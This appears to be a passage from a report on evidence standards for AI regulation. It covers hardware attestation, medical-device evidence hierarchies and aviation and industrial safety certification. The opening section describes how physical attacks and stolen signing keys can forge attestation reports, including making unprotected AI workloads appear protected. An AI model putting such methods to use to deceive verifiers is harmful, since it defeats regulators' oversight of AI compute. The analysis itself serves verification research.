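Hardware attestation takes far less computation than cryptographic proof, so regulators would probably prefer it if they could trust the hardware. In autumn 2025, however, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can often defeat the attestation.

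*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer who builds systems on trusted hardware, summarises two of the attacks. WireTap extracted a signing key from older Intel servers, and TEE.fail did the same for newer ones. The TEE.fail researchers used a stolen key to forge a report with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's verification process gave it the highest trust level. The Hacker News (2025) reported that TEE.fail also affects AMD's processors, and that attackers can use the stolen keys to make unprotected AI workloads appear to have Nvidia's protection.

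| Attack | What the researchers broke | Reported cost and time | Maker's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Attestation on older Intel servers | Under $1,000; under 45 minutes | Intel: physical attacks of this type are out of scope |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Attestation on newer Intel and AMD servers, and through them on Nvidia AI chips | Under $1,000; about 15 minutes | Intel: out of scope; AMD: no fix planned |
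| Attack on AMD's security processor, published August 2026 | Potentially, control of the processor that protects the environment | Not stated | AMD: out of scope, but fixed anyway |

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the research did not change the company's position that physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also excludes them, as does AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which concerns a separate attack. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) announces fixes for a physical attack that was also out of scope. According to the forum post, a software update can't repair the weakness behind WireTap and TEE.fail, so the affected servers will have it for as long as they are in use.

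The makers' position is defensible for the customers they had in mind. A bank that rents a server from a large cloud company mainly worries about hackers and other tenants, who can't physically reach the server. But a regulator may be checking an AI developer that owns the data center and so has physical access to the hardware.

The strength of a signed report therefore depends on who controls the hardware. Suppose 99% of honest companies can produce a valid report. A dishonest company that rents its servers from an independent cloud provider might have a 1% chance of forging one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 99. If owning the servers raises that chance to 50%, the ratio falls to about 2. These percentages are invented, but the same report could easily be strong evidence from one company and weak from another.

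### Chip makers, custody and revocation

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that trusted hardware separates the company that runs the chip from the one that secures it. A regulator then has to trust the chip maker instead of trusting the AI company to report its model honestly.

Birkholz and colleagues warn that attackers can forge reports if they compromise the factory process that gives each chip its key. A manufacturer that generates keys outside the chip must keep them secret until they are installed. If it encrypts them in transit, it must also protect the keys used for that encryption. Generating the key inside the chip avoids much of this, but the manufacturer must still make sure it certifies the chip's key and not an attacker's.

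A government might also force a chip maker to cooperate. The forum post speculates that Intel and AMD keep the secret material from which they derive each processor's keys, and that American authorities could demand it. Foreign governments would have reason to worry about this possibility.

If a signing key is stolen, a verifier can reject reports signed with it, but only once someone has noticed the theft. Even then, it may be unclear which earlier reports were genuine. A public log like the one Schnabl and colleagues propose would help, because a thief can't add a forged report to last year's entries. A regulator that knew roughly when the theft happened could keep relying on reports logged before then.

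Ordinary attestation also doesn't show where a machine is. According to the forum post, a server in a basement can produce a report that looks exactly like one from Google's data centres, because Google doesn't sign a statement that the machine is its own. Amazon's system does identify Amazon as the operator, but Amazon then vouches for both the building and the hardware. Intel has designed an endorsement that would let any operator sign for the processors it controls. Resetting a processor would cancel the endorsement, making it easier to recover from a stolen key. When the post appeared, Intel had not yet released the tools for this.

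A signature from the building's operator is useful to regulators mainly if the operator is independent of the developer. A developer that signs for its own data centre is self-attesting to the one thing the chip can't check.

### A draft scale for attestation results

*Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), a draft IETF standard, grades attestation results in four tiers. "Affirming" means the verifier supports a claim about the machine, "warning" means it has found a concern, and "contraindicated" means the machine is untrustworthy in that respect. "None" means the verifier makes no claim. The May 2026 draft was due to expire on 19 November.

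A verifier gives separate grades for up to eight aspects of a machine:

- its identity
- its hardware
- its configuration
- the programs it has loaded
- its files
- whether outsiders can read its memory
- whether it encrypts stored secrets
- whether its data comes from trustworthy sources

The verifier must give each aspect the most serious grade that applies, and the draft doesn't average the grades into a single score. A regulator could therefore require "affirming" for the loaded programs and accept a "warning" about stored files. This is better than a single score because strong encryption can't make up for running the wrong model.

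But none of the eight grades directly covers who has physical control of the machine. A verifier that didn't know about a stolen key could give a forged report "affirming" grades throughout. The draft also doesn't require verifiers to prove how they reached a grade, although they should publish the types of checks they make. Two verifiers could give the same grade after checks of very different quality.

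### Checking international agreements

Governments might one day agree to limit the computing power used to train a model, and want to check that the others comply. The Paris Call sets no such limits, so it contains nothing that hardware could be used to check. Verifying a treaty that did set limits would be the hardest use of attestation, because each government could get physical access to the chips on its own territory and could spend far more than $1,000 on an attack.

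The parts of such a system are at very different stages of development. Attestation of a single server is already a commercial product. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips working together, but Asad and Grunseid tested training on only one server with eight chips and did not measure protected transfers between servers. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust an American chip maker, but the published systems for proving training are much too slow for frontier models. None of the experiments described here involved a government trying to cheat.

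Signed attestation reports cannot reveal chips outside the system. A country could attest every server in its declared data centres and still train a forbidden model in a secret one. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as records of chip sales and electricity use, to find undeclared sites.

Governments could rely less on any one manufacturer by repeating a sample of each other's declared calculations on their own hardware. According to the forum post, this makes results more trustworthy, because one honest participant is enough to expose a false result, but every participant that holds secrets could leak them. Rival governments would be reluctant to hand over the weights of their best models. They could more easily start with declared servers in a jointly guarded building, where neither side could tamper with the hardware unobserved.

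## How medical device regulators rank evidence

Medical device regulators have graded products and evidence for about fifty years, and AI regulators can learn from both their rules and their failures. A device's risk class largely determines which route its manufacturer must take to reach the market, and the route determines what evidence the manufacturer must supply. More dangerous devices are supposed to need stronger evidence, but some dangerous devices have reached patients with very little.

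### The American classes and routes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts devices into three classes. *21 CFR Part 860* (2024) puts a device in Class I if "general controls", such as registration and record-keeping, are enough to give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, also need special controls written for their type. Class III is for devices, such as pacemakers, that those controls can't make safe enough.

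Most Class I devices can go on sale without any review. For the rest, there are three main routes:

| Route | Typical devices | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Class II | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | The device itself is safe and effective, given suitable controls |
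| Premarket approval | Class III | The device itself is safe and effective, generally with clinical trials |

In a 510(k) comparison, the new device must have the same intended use as an older one, called the predicate, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, points out that a device cleared this way can then serve as the predicate for another. For premarket approval, by contrast, one or more "pivotal" clinical studies generally provide the main evidence, according to the FDA's *Design Considerations for Pivotal Clinical Investigations for Medical Devices* (2013). In a 1996 case, the US Supreme Court cited estimates that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing an application for premarket approval and 20 hours reviewing a 510(k).

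Because of the De Novo route, the amount of evidence a manufacturer needs depends on what other companies have already sold as well as on how much harm the device could do. If two devices are equally dangerous, the manufacturer of the first has to show that the device works, but the manufacturer of the second only has to show that its device resembles the first.

### Valid scientific evidence

American law also limits what counts as evidence. Section 860.7 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires "valid scientific evidence", which can come from:

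- well-controlled investigations
- studies with only partial controls
- objective trials that lack a matched control group
- detailed case histories compiled by qualified experts
- reports of substantial experience with a device already on the market

The regulation lists types of evidence roughly from strong to weak, but doesn't present the list as a ranking. The evidence required may vary with the device, its conditions of use, its warnings and how much experience people have with it. Under the U.S. Code, well-controlled investigations are the default way to establish that a device is effective, but the government may accept other valid scientific evidence if qualified experts could fairly conclude from it that the device will do what its label claims.

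The regulation does not accept isolated case reports, random experience, reports without enough detail for scientific evaluation, or unsubstantiated opinions as evidence that a device is safe or effective. However, the FDA may use them to identify a device whose safety or effectiveness is questionable. This is sensible because a surgeon's story about one patient who did well is very little evidence of how other patients will do, but a story about an implant that broke may be a good reason to investigate. An AI regulator could treat anecdotes from users in the same way.

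The FDA has "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe when valid evidence shows that its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. The term therefore covers both the strength of the evidence and the safety of the device, so it is a poor model for a scale meant to separate them. Accountants use the same term only to describe how confident the auditor is.

### Twelve ranks of evidence in the EU

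The EU sorts medical devices into four main classes, I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers can declare for themselves that most Class I devices comply, while higher classes need assessment by a notified body, the kind of private assessor that the AI Act also uses. Class III and implantable devices normally need clinical investigations, meaning studies in patients, although some devices with a history on the market are exempt. The law doesn't define "sufficient clinical evidence", and manufacturers of every class of device must specify and justify how much is enough.

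The most explicit ranking is in the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Clinical evidence needed for medical devices previously CE marked* (2020), known as MDCG 2020-6. The group represents the EU's member states. Its guidance covers "legacy" devices, which manufacturers had already certified under the EU's older rules and now have to certify again under stricter ones. An appendix suggests this order, from strongest to weakest:

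| Rank | Evidence | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-quality clinical investigations covering all versions, uses and patient groups | May be unnecessary for some familiar devices |
| 2 | High-quality clinical investigations with some gaps | The manufacturer must justify the gaps or narrow the device's purpose |
| 3 | High-quality data collections, such as patient registries | The registry must represent the device adequately |
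| 4 | Studies that may have flaws but still give usable figures | Includes much of the published literature |
| 5 | Data from an equivalent device | The manufacturer must justify relying on it |
| 6 | The state of the art, including data from similar devices | Supports only "well-established technologies" |
| 7 | Complaints and incident reports | Useful for spotting trends, but many incidents go unreported |
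| 8 | Surveys and other active monitoring after sale | Prone to bias |
| 9 | Individual case reports | Hard to generalise |
| 10 | Compliance with the non-clinical parts of official specifications | Clinical parts would rank higher |
| 11 | Simulated use, or tests on animals or cadavers | Not clinical data |
| 12 | Laboratory tests and compliance with standards | Not clinical data |

The appendix links the ranks to risk classes at only one point. Legacy devices that are implantable or in Class III need sufficient clinical data at rank 4 or better, unless they are well-established technologies. A device is well-established if it has a simple, stable design, well-known performance and a long history on the market, and its type has not been associated with safety problems. The manufacturer of such a device may be able to combine evidence from lower ranks, but complaints and incident reports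 alone are never enough. Non-implantable devices below Class III have no minimum rank and, in exceptional cases, can qualify without any clinical data.

The exception for well-established devices makes sense because regulators are already confident in them. If surgeons have used a type of suture for decades without trouble, modest new evidence is enough. No frontier AI model could qualify for the exception, because designs change every few months.

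Under the guidance, the order is rough and may vary with the device, the requirement and the quality of each source. The guidance also warns against confusing "levels of evidence", which rank study designs, with the "level of clinical evidence" that the law requires. That level depends on study design, but also on how much evidence there is, how complete it is and how good the statistics are.

MDCG 2020-6 isn't legally binding, but manufacturers may come to treat its evidence hierarchy as a rule. NSAI, an Irish notified body, tells manufacturers of legacy devices to consider applying the document's "requirements", including the hierarchy. The EU has also paid for work on a broader hierarchy. CORE-MD's *Recommendations for a hierarchy of clinical evidence for high-risk medical devices* (2024) covers high-risk devices generally and includes recommendations on study design.

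### NICE's tiers for digital health

Unlike regulators, buyers also want to know whether a product is worth the money. NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to use, wrote a framework for buyers of health apps and other digital products. In the first version, the least demanding tier required little more than a plausible account of how the product worked, according to the law firm Covington (2018). For tier 3b, the best-practice standard was a high-quality randomised trial in a relevant setting.

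NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018), in the version updated in August 2022, has three tiers. Tier A covers products that save staff time or money, such as some electronic prescribing systems. Tier B covers messaging, health diaries and general advice. Tier C covers products that affect the care of individual patients, and it is the only tier in which companies must show effectiveness:

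| What a tier C product does | Evidence of effectiveness |
|---|---|
| Informs later decisions about care | Evaluations in ordinary use, or studies of test accuracy |
| Drives the next test or treatment | At least one high-quality study showing better outcomes, which may include test accuracy |
| Diagnoses a condition | At least one high-quality study, such as a comparison with a reliable test |
| Treats a condition | At least one high-quality study of the treatment's effects, preferably a randomised trial |

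Like the American and European systems, NICE uses potential harm to decide how much evidence to ask for. But it asks for some evidence that regulators may not. Under its suggested mapping to British device classes, software that guides treatment of a non-serious condition would be in the lowest class, where manufacturers usually assess their own devices. NICE would still expect at least one high-quality study.

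NICE also warns that an accurate test isn't necessarily useful. If a program correctly detects a disease but doctors don't treat patients any differently, nobody benefits. For AI products, NICE suggests a trial in "silent mode", in which the program analyses data from a hospital's own patients but staff don't use the results. This shows whether the program works on local data before it can hurt anyone, but not how doctors would respond to its advice.

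The framework is voluntary, and NICE says that meeting it doesn't amount to endorsement or regulatory approval. The 2022 version was still the latest listed in May 2026. However, a digital product will typically need to be in Tier C to be eligible for a NICE evaluation, according to the NHS's *Understanding routes to NICE health technology assessment*.

### The FDA's credibility framework

The FDA has also proposed a way to decide how much to trust an AI model that a drug company uses to produce evidence. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out seven steps. The company defines the question, defines what the model will do to help answer it, and assesses the "model risk". It then plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is good enough for that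 use.

Model risk combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the result of a wrong decision would be. The FDA gives two hypothetical examples:

| Use of the model | Influence | Consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| It alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect | High | High | High |
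| It checks how full every vial of a drug is, while staff also measure a sample from each batch | Low | High | Medium |

A higher-risk model has to meet stricter performance criteria, and the company has to give the FDA more detail. If the evidence is insufficient, the company can test the model more rigorously, add data, add safeguards, change its modelling approach, or revise or abandon the proposed use. It can also reduce the model's influence by using other evidence. In the first example, a doctor could examine each participant before sending anyone home.

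This last option is the framework's best idea for AI regulators. A developer that can't prove its model is reliable may be able to reduce how much depends on it. But the extra check has to be real. If the doctor approves whatever the model recommends, the model's influence is still high.

The framework applies only to AI used in decisions about drugs, excluding drug discovery and routine office work. It was still a non-binding draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026). The timing of the FDA's broader AI plans is also uncertain because its commissioner and chief AI officer both left in 2026 (Bilodeau, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, 2026). The acting commissioner says AI remains a top priority.

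In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a separate discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper also rates risk on two axes: how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the basic approach but wants the FDA to refine it. Both FDA schemes grade how much evidence to demand, but they don't rank one kind of evidence above another.

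### How GRADE moves evidence up and down

Doctors who write treatment guidelines use a more flexible method called GRADE, which an international working group began developing in 2000. It rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Each rating covers all the relevant studies on one outcome. For a given drug, certainty could be high for pain relief and very low for a rare side effect, because trials with a few hundred patients rarely detect such effects.

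The study design sets the starting grade. Randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, start at high. Observational studies, which follow patients whose treatment the researchers didn't assign, traditionally start at low. The raters then look for five problems that can lower the grade:

- flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- results that disagree with each other
- patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from the ones in question
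- too little data for a precise estimate
- signs that researchers left unfavourable results unpublished

Three features can raise the grade of observational studies. The first is a large effect. As a rule of thumb, halving or doubling a risk can raise the grade by one level, and a fivefold change can raise it by two. The second is a dose-response pattern, in which patients who get more of the treatment show a larger effect. The third is that the likely biases would have hidden the effect, so the true effect is probably at least as large as the one observed.

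In an invented example, a trial randomly assigned 40 patients to get a new implant or not, but the doctors who judged the results knew which patients had it. The trial's evidence starts at high and loses one level for possible bias and another for its small size, so it ends at low. A careful observational study of 20,000 patients found that the implant cut deaths by 90%. Its evidence starts at low and gains two levels for the very large effect, so it ends at high. A fixed ranking by study design would have put the small trial above the observational study.

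MDCG 2020-6 ranks evidence partly by quality, with high-quality investigations at the top and studies with potential flaws at rank 4. But a dramatic result can't raise the rank of a case series or a laboratory test, and the document gives manufacturers no method for rating several studies together.

GRADE also separates certainty from the strength of a recommendation. A panel can strongly recommend a cheap, harmless treatment for a deadly disease even when the evidence that it works is weak. The same distinction applies when AI regulators decide whether to restrict a model before they have good evidence that it is dangerous.

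### Objections to fixed rankings

Philosophers of science have criticised evidence rankings since the early 2000s, and their objections also apply partly to GRADE. John Worrall questions the special status of randomisation. Any single trial can put more of the sicker patients in one group by chance, and patients can differ in so many ways that some imbalance is likely. Random assignment therefore doesn't guarantee that the groups are balanced in every respect, known and unknown, as its supporters often say.

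Worrall's main example is a machine called ECMO, which adds oxygen to the blood of newborn babies whose lungs are failing. Doctors had estimated that about 80% of such babies died with conventional care, while most of those treated with ECMO lived. Researchers ran randomised trials anyway. In the first, one baby received conventional care and died, and 11 received ECMO and survived. In a later British trial, 54 of 92 babies assigned to conventional care died, compared with 30 of 93 assigned to ECMO. Worrall argues that the earlier evidence was good enough, and that babies died because of a fixed belief in randomisation.

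Nancy Cartwright objects that a good trial shows that a treatment worked for the people in the trial, but it takes further evidence to show that it will work somewhere else. She and Jeremy Hardie discuss an experiment in Tennessee in which pupils randomly assigned to smaller classes got better test scores. California then cut class sizes across the state, but it didn't have enough qualified teachers or classrooms, and the gains were disappointing. Similarly, a model that passed a safety test in English in a laboratory could still behave unsafely in another language or outside the laboratory.

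Jacob Stegenga objects to ranking evidence by study design, because the quality of evidence depends on many features and a ranking is based on only one or two of them. More detailed scoring systems don't solve the problem, because different systems give conflicting results. When researchers led by Peter Jüni applied 25 quality scales to the same 17 trials of a blood-thinning drug, which trials rated as good depended on the scale, and the choice of scale could reverse the apparent relationship between a trial's quality and the drug's benefit.

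Defenders of rankings have good replies to some of these criticisms. Random assignment stops researchers from steering healthier patients towards the treatment they favour, as Worrall accepts, though it may not balance everything. Margins of error also allow for chance differences between groups. Jeremy Howick defends a modified ranking in which comparative trials usually count for more, but a large enough effect in an observational study can outweigh the plausible biases. His ranking would cover the ECMO case, and GRADE's rules for large effects work similarly. GRADE also partly answers Cartwright's point by lowering the grade when the patients studied differ from those in question. Some newer GRADE guidance lets observational studies start with a high grade if raters assess bias with a suitably strict tool.

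Stegenga's objection is harder to answer, because every adjustment adds a judgement and two panels can judge the same studies differently. This is a practical problem for regulators because a manufacturer, unlike most medical panels, has a financial stake in the grade and can hire experts to argue that its weak study deserves a better one. A fixed minimum, such as the EU's rank 4, is cruder but much harder to dispute. The best arrangement is probably a fixed minimum for the most dangerous products, with GRADE-style judgement above it.

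### How many AI devices have clinical validation

Most AI medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, so their manufacturers may not need to test them on patients. The FDA had authorised over 878 Class II AI devices by March 2024, according to *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*.

The share of AI medical devices with good evidence depends on which kind of study counts. Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, cite an earlier finding that companies had publicly reported clinical performance studies for only about half of these devices. Such studies typically test whether the software gets the right answer, for instance whether it finds tumours that specialists have already marked on stored scans. A stricter test is whether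 patients do better. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, only three devices, or about 0.2%, have been tested this way. Radiology software made up 78% of the 1,357 devices.

Three out of 1,357 sounds worse than it is. A program that measures the size of a heart on a scan may be useful if it measures accurately, and a trial to show that it saves lives would be slow and expensive. But an accuracy study isn't enough to support a maker's advertised claim that the program improves care.

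Two studies suggest that devices without clinical evidence have more problems after they go on sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, according to MedTech Dive, and devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, which a clinical study might have found before the devices went on sale. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the figures.

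Ren and Caiani examined 903 devices and found that those with missing information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. The estimated rate of recall was 3.33 times as high for devices with reports of incorrect use as for those without, but the 95% interval ran from 0.97 to 10.71, so the data are barely consistent with no difference.

Both studies are observational, so GRADE would traditionally start them at low certainty. Companies that skip clinical studies may also be careless in other ways that lead to recalls. Recalls are an imperfect measure of danger, since a widely used device will generate more complaints than a rarely used one, and a conscientious company may recall a device that a worse company would leave on sale. Missing information about a study doesn't prove that nobody did one. Still, two analyses that point in the same direction make it reasonable to ask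 for clinical validation before authorisation, especially since so many recalls came early.

An older comparison is weaker. According to Ren and Caiani, a 2021 study of high-risk devices found that most recalls involved devices that came through the 510(k) route. But far more devices take that route than premarket approval, so 510(k) devices could account for most recalls even if they were just as safe as devices with premarket approval.

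### When equivalence stands in for evidence

A more basic problem with the 510(k) route is that each device can be cleared for resembling the one before it without anyone testing the original. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared* explains that gaps in evidence can spread along chains of predicates, many of which lack rigorous clinical validation. Small differences also add up. If each new device can be 3% less reliable than its predicate without a reviewer noticing, then after ten generations a device could be 26% less reliable than the first, even though every comparison looked acceptable.

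The ASR XL, a hip implant with a metal ball that moved in a metal cup, shows how badly clearance by comparison can go. Its maker, Johnson & Johnson's DePuy division, obtained 510(k) clearance by comparing it with earlier hips, without a clinical trial of the device. In 2013 Brent Ardaugh and colleagues traced its ancestry through 95 devices over more than five decades, back to hips that surgeons had used before the American device law of 1976. Some of those ancestors had metal joints, others contributed only a particular part or shape, and no reviewer had clinical evidence that the combination worked.

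In many patients, the ball and cup shed particles of cobalt and chromium, which damaged the surrounding tissue. British registry data showed that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years. DePuy recalled the ASR XL and a related hip in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of the two devices combined worldwide.

The hip was cleared legally, so the misuse lay in treating a finding of equivalence as a finding of safety. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, concluded in 2011 that the 510(k) process was not designed to determine whether devices are safe and effective, and recommended replacing it. The FDA kept it. A legal article posted on the FDA Law Blog defends the process as efficient, predictable and adaptable, and argues that it lets the FDA ensure that a broad range of moderate-risk devices are safe and effective.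 This is plausible for a new model of a familiar thermometer. A two-year trial of the hip might have missed many of the failures, which the registry revealed because it followed patients for longer, but the trial would at least have tested the hip itself.

The EU now restricts equivalence more tightly. MDCG 2020-6 ranks data from an equivalent device fifth, below a flawed study of the device itself. According to docmcp's *MDCG 2020-5*, a summary of separate EU guidance, the two devices must have similar technical, biological and clinical features. A manufacturer must choose a single device for comparison and can't combine the best features of several. For Class III and implantable devices, it also needs a contract giving it access to the other manufacturer's technical documents, and a competitor has little reason to sign one.

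AI developers will find equivalence claims attractive because they release new models so often. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already lets a developer skip outside testing if its model is similarly safe to a suitable reference model. Regulators could prevent long chains of comparisons by requiring that outsiders have tested every reference model directly.

### The PIP breast implants

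Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold breast implants to roughly 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide. Its German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system in 1997. The EU moved breast implants into Class III in 2003, and TÜV Rheinland then examined the design documents too. The approved design used medical-grade silicone gel from an American supplier, but PIP filled most of its implants with a much cheaper gel it made from industrial silicone.

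TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. Before they arrived, employees hid the unapproved materials and prepared records that mentioned only the approved gel. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the auditors. In those ten years, the auditors never tested a finished implant or examined PIP's business records. The invoices might have exposed the fraud, because PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

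French inspectors discovered the fraud because surgeons reported that too many implants were rupturing. The inspectors went to the factory in March 2010, found the unapproved gel and stopped sales. A British government review concluded in 2012 that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, though it found no evidence that the gel caused long-term illness. A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud in 2013.

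TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They did have to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, until a Paris appeal court held in 2021 that it had.

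PIP's implants were in the highest risk class for most of this period and had passed the most demanding assessment available. But the assessment covered the approved design and the company's procedures, and the implants women received did not match that design. Even a perfect clinical trial of the approved implant would not have provided evidence about the one on sale. An AI company that shows auditors one model and sells another would create the same problem, which hardware attestation is meant to catch. Complaints from surgeons, a low-ranking kind of evidence, exposed PIP, so a regulator that ignored everything below rank 4 would have missed the warning.

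The EU's current device regulation requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers without notice at least once every five years. During these visits they must test a sample of the products, or a sample from the production line, to check that it matches the device they approved.

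## Aviation and industrial safety certification

Aviation regulators also ask for more evidence where a failure would do more harm, but they grade each function of an aircraft separately. An error in the software that moves the tail could kill everyone on board, so that software needs more evidence than the seat-back entertainment system. Makers of industrial safety equipment grade functions in a similar way. In both industries, the worst failures have to be so rare that nobody can measure how often they happen, and engineers have argued for decades about what evidence to accept instead of a measurement.

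### How severity sets the software level

Before anyone writes the software, engineers work out how each function could fail and how bad the worst result would be. A function can stop working, do the wrong thing, or act when it shouldn't. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) notes that the last two are often more serious than the first. The severity of the worst result determines how rare the failure has to be and the software's level under the DO-178C guidance.

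| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft can't continue to fly and land safely | 1 in a billion | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or an overloaded crew | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | May exceed 1 in 100,000 | 26 | 2 |
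| E | No effect on safety | No limit | 0 | 0 |

The totals in the fourth column match those in *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools. Rapita's counts for independence are three higher at Levels A to D, probably because they include three objectives about dealing with the certification authority. "Independence" means only that someone other than the author checks the work. That person can be a colleague, so the requirement is much weaker than a third-party audit.

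Rushby traces the figure of one in a billion to a calculation for a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has 10 critical systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failures, there are 100 ways to lose an aircraft. Keeping the expected number of such failures over the fleet's life to about one requires each kind to occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Many modern fleets have thousands of aircraft, so the same rate now allows more accidents than the calculation suggests.

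According to *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), a developer that uses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the software's level. The largest increase is from Level D to Level C, which adds 36 objectives, many about documenting and checking the software's detailed design. The failures that Level A guards against have to be 100 times rarer than those for Level B, but Level A adds only two objectives; the larger difference is that 12 more objectives need an independent check.

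The reasons for these differences between levels are hard to find. In *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to reconstruct the argument behind DO-178C. For many objectives, they found no stated reason why meeting them was enough. The experts who wrote the guidance generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they often disagreed about the reasons, and even more about which objectives belonged at which level.

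### One objective from Level D to Level A

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's code the tests exercise. Developers write the tests from the software's requirements, then check which parts of the code ran. Suppose a program should allow reverse thrust only when the left and right wheels are both on the ground, but a programmer has written "or" instead of "and". The table shows the smallest set of tests that would satisfy each level, using the definitions of coverage that LDRA, another maker of testing tools, gives:

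| Level | Coverage required | Wheels on the ground in each test | Do the tests find the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | None | No test needed for coverage | No |
| C | Every statement runs at least once | Both | No |
| B | Every decision also comes out both true and false | Both; neither | No |
| A | Every condition also changes the outcome by itself | Neither; left only; right only | Yes |

At Levels A and B, someone independent must also confirm the coverage. The Level A criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), is demanding but practical. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, but MC/DC can require as few as 11 tests.

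Rushby points out that MC/DC serves at least three purposes. It makes the tests thorough, it forces developers to write detailed requirements (because tests based on vague ones wouldn't reach every branch of the code), and it exposes code that no requirement calls for. A developer that replaced MC/DC with another thorough test could therefore lose the last two benefits without noticing, since DO-178C doesn't explain what each objective is for.

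Even full code coverage can't reveal a missing requirement. If nobody considered what should happen when a wheel sensor sticks, the program may have no code for that case, and the coverage report will still show 100%.

### Safety integrity levels in industry

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a chemical tank gets too high. It gives each safety function a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. PR electronics, a maker of industrial electronics, lists the bands:

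| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for functions used rarely | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions used often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |

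Suppose the pressure in a tank would reach a dangerous level once every five years, and the company can tolerate an explosion at most once in 10,000 years. The shutdown system can then fail at most once in 2,000 demands, which requires SIL 3. If the company adds a relief valve that handles nine out of ten of these events, the shutdown system can fail once in 200 demands, and SIL 2 is enough. The required SIL therefore depends on the other protection in place as well as on how bad an explosion would be.

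For hardware, engineers can estimate whether a design falls in the right band from records of how often its parts break. Software doesn't wear out. It fails because of mistakes that were there from the start, and there are no comparable records for a program someone has just written. IEC 61508 instead has tables of techniques. As Perforce's *What Is IEC 61508?* explains, the tables mark a technique as "recommended", "highly recommended" or neither, depending on the SIL. They also mark a few as "not recommended". These are some of the entries in the 2010 edition:

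| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that run every statement | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Tests that run every branch | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| MC/DC | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal methods for writing requirements | Neither | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
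| Using AI to correct faults | Neither | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |

A developer that skips a highly recommended technique has to justify the decision to its assessor. The tables are therefore more flexible than DO-178C's objectives, but two SIL 3 programs can be supported by quite different evidence.

### Why testing can't show one failure in a billion hours

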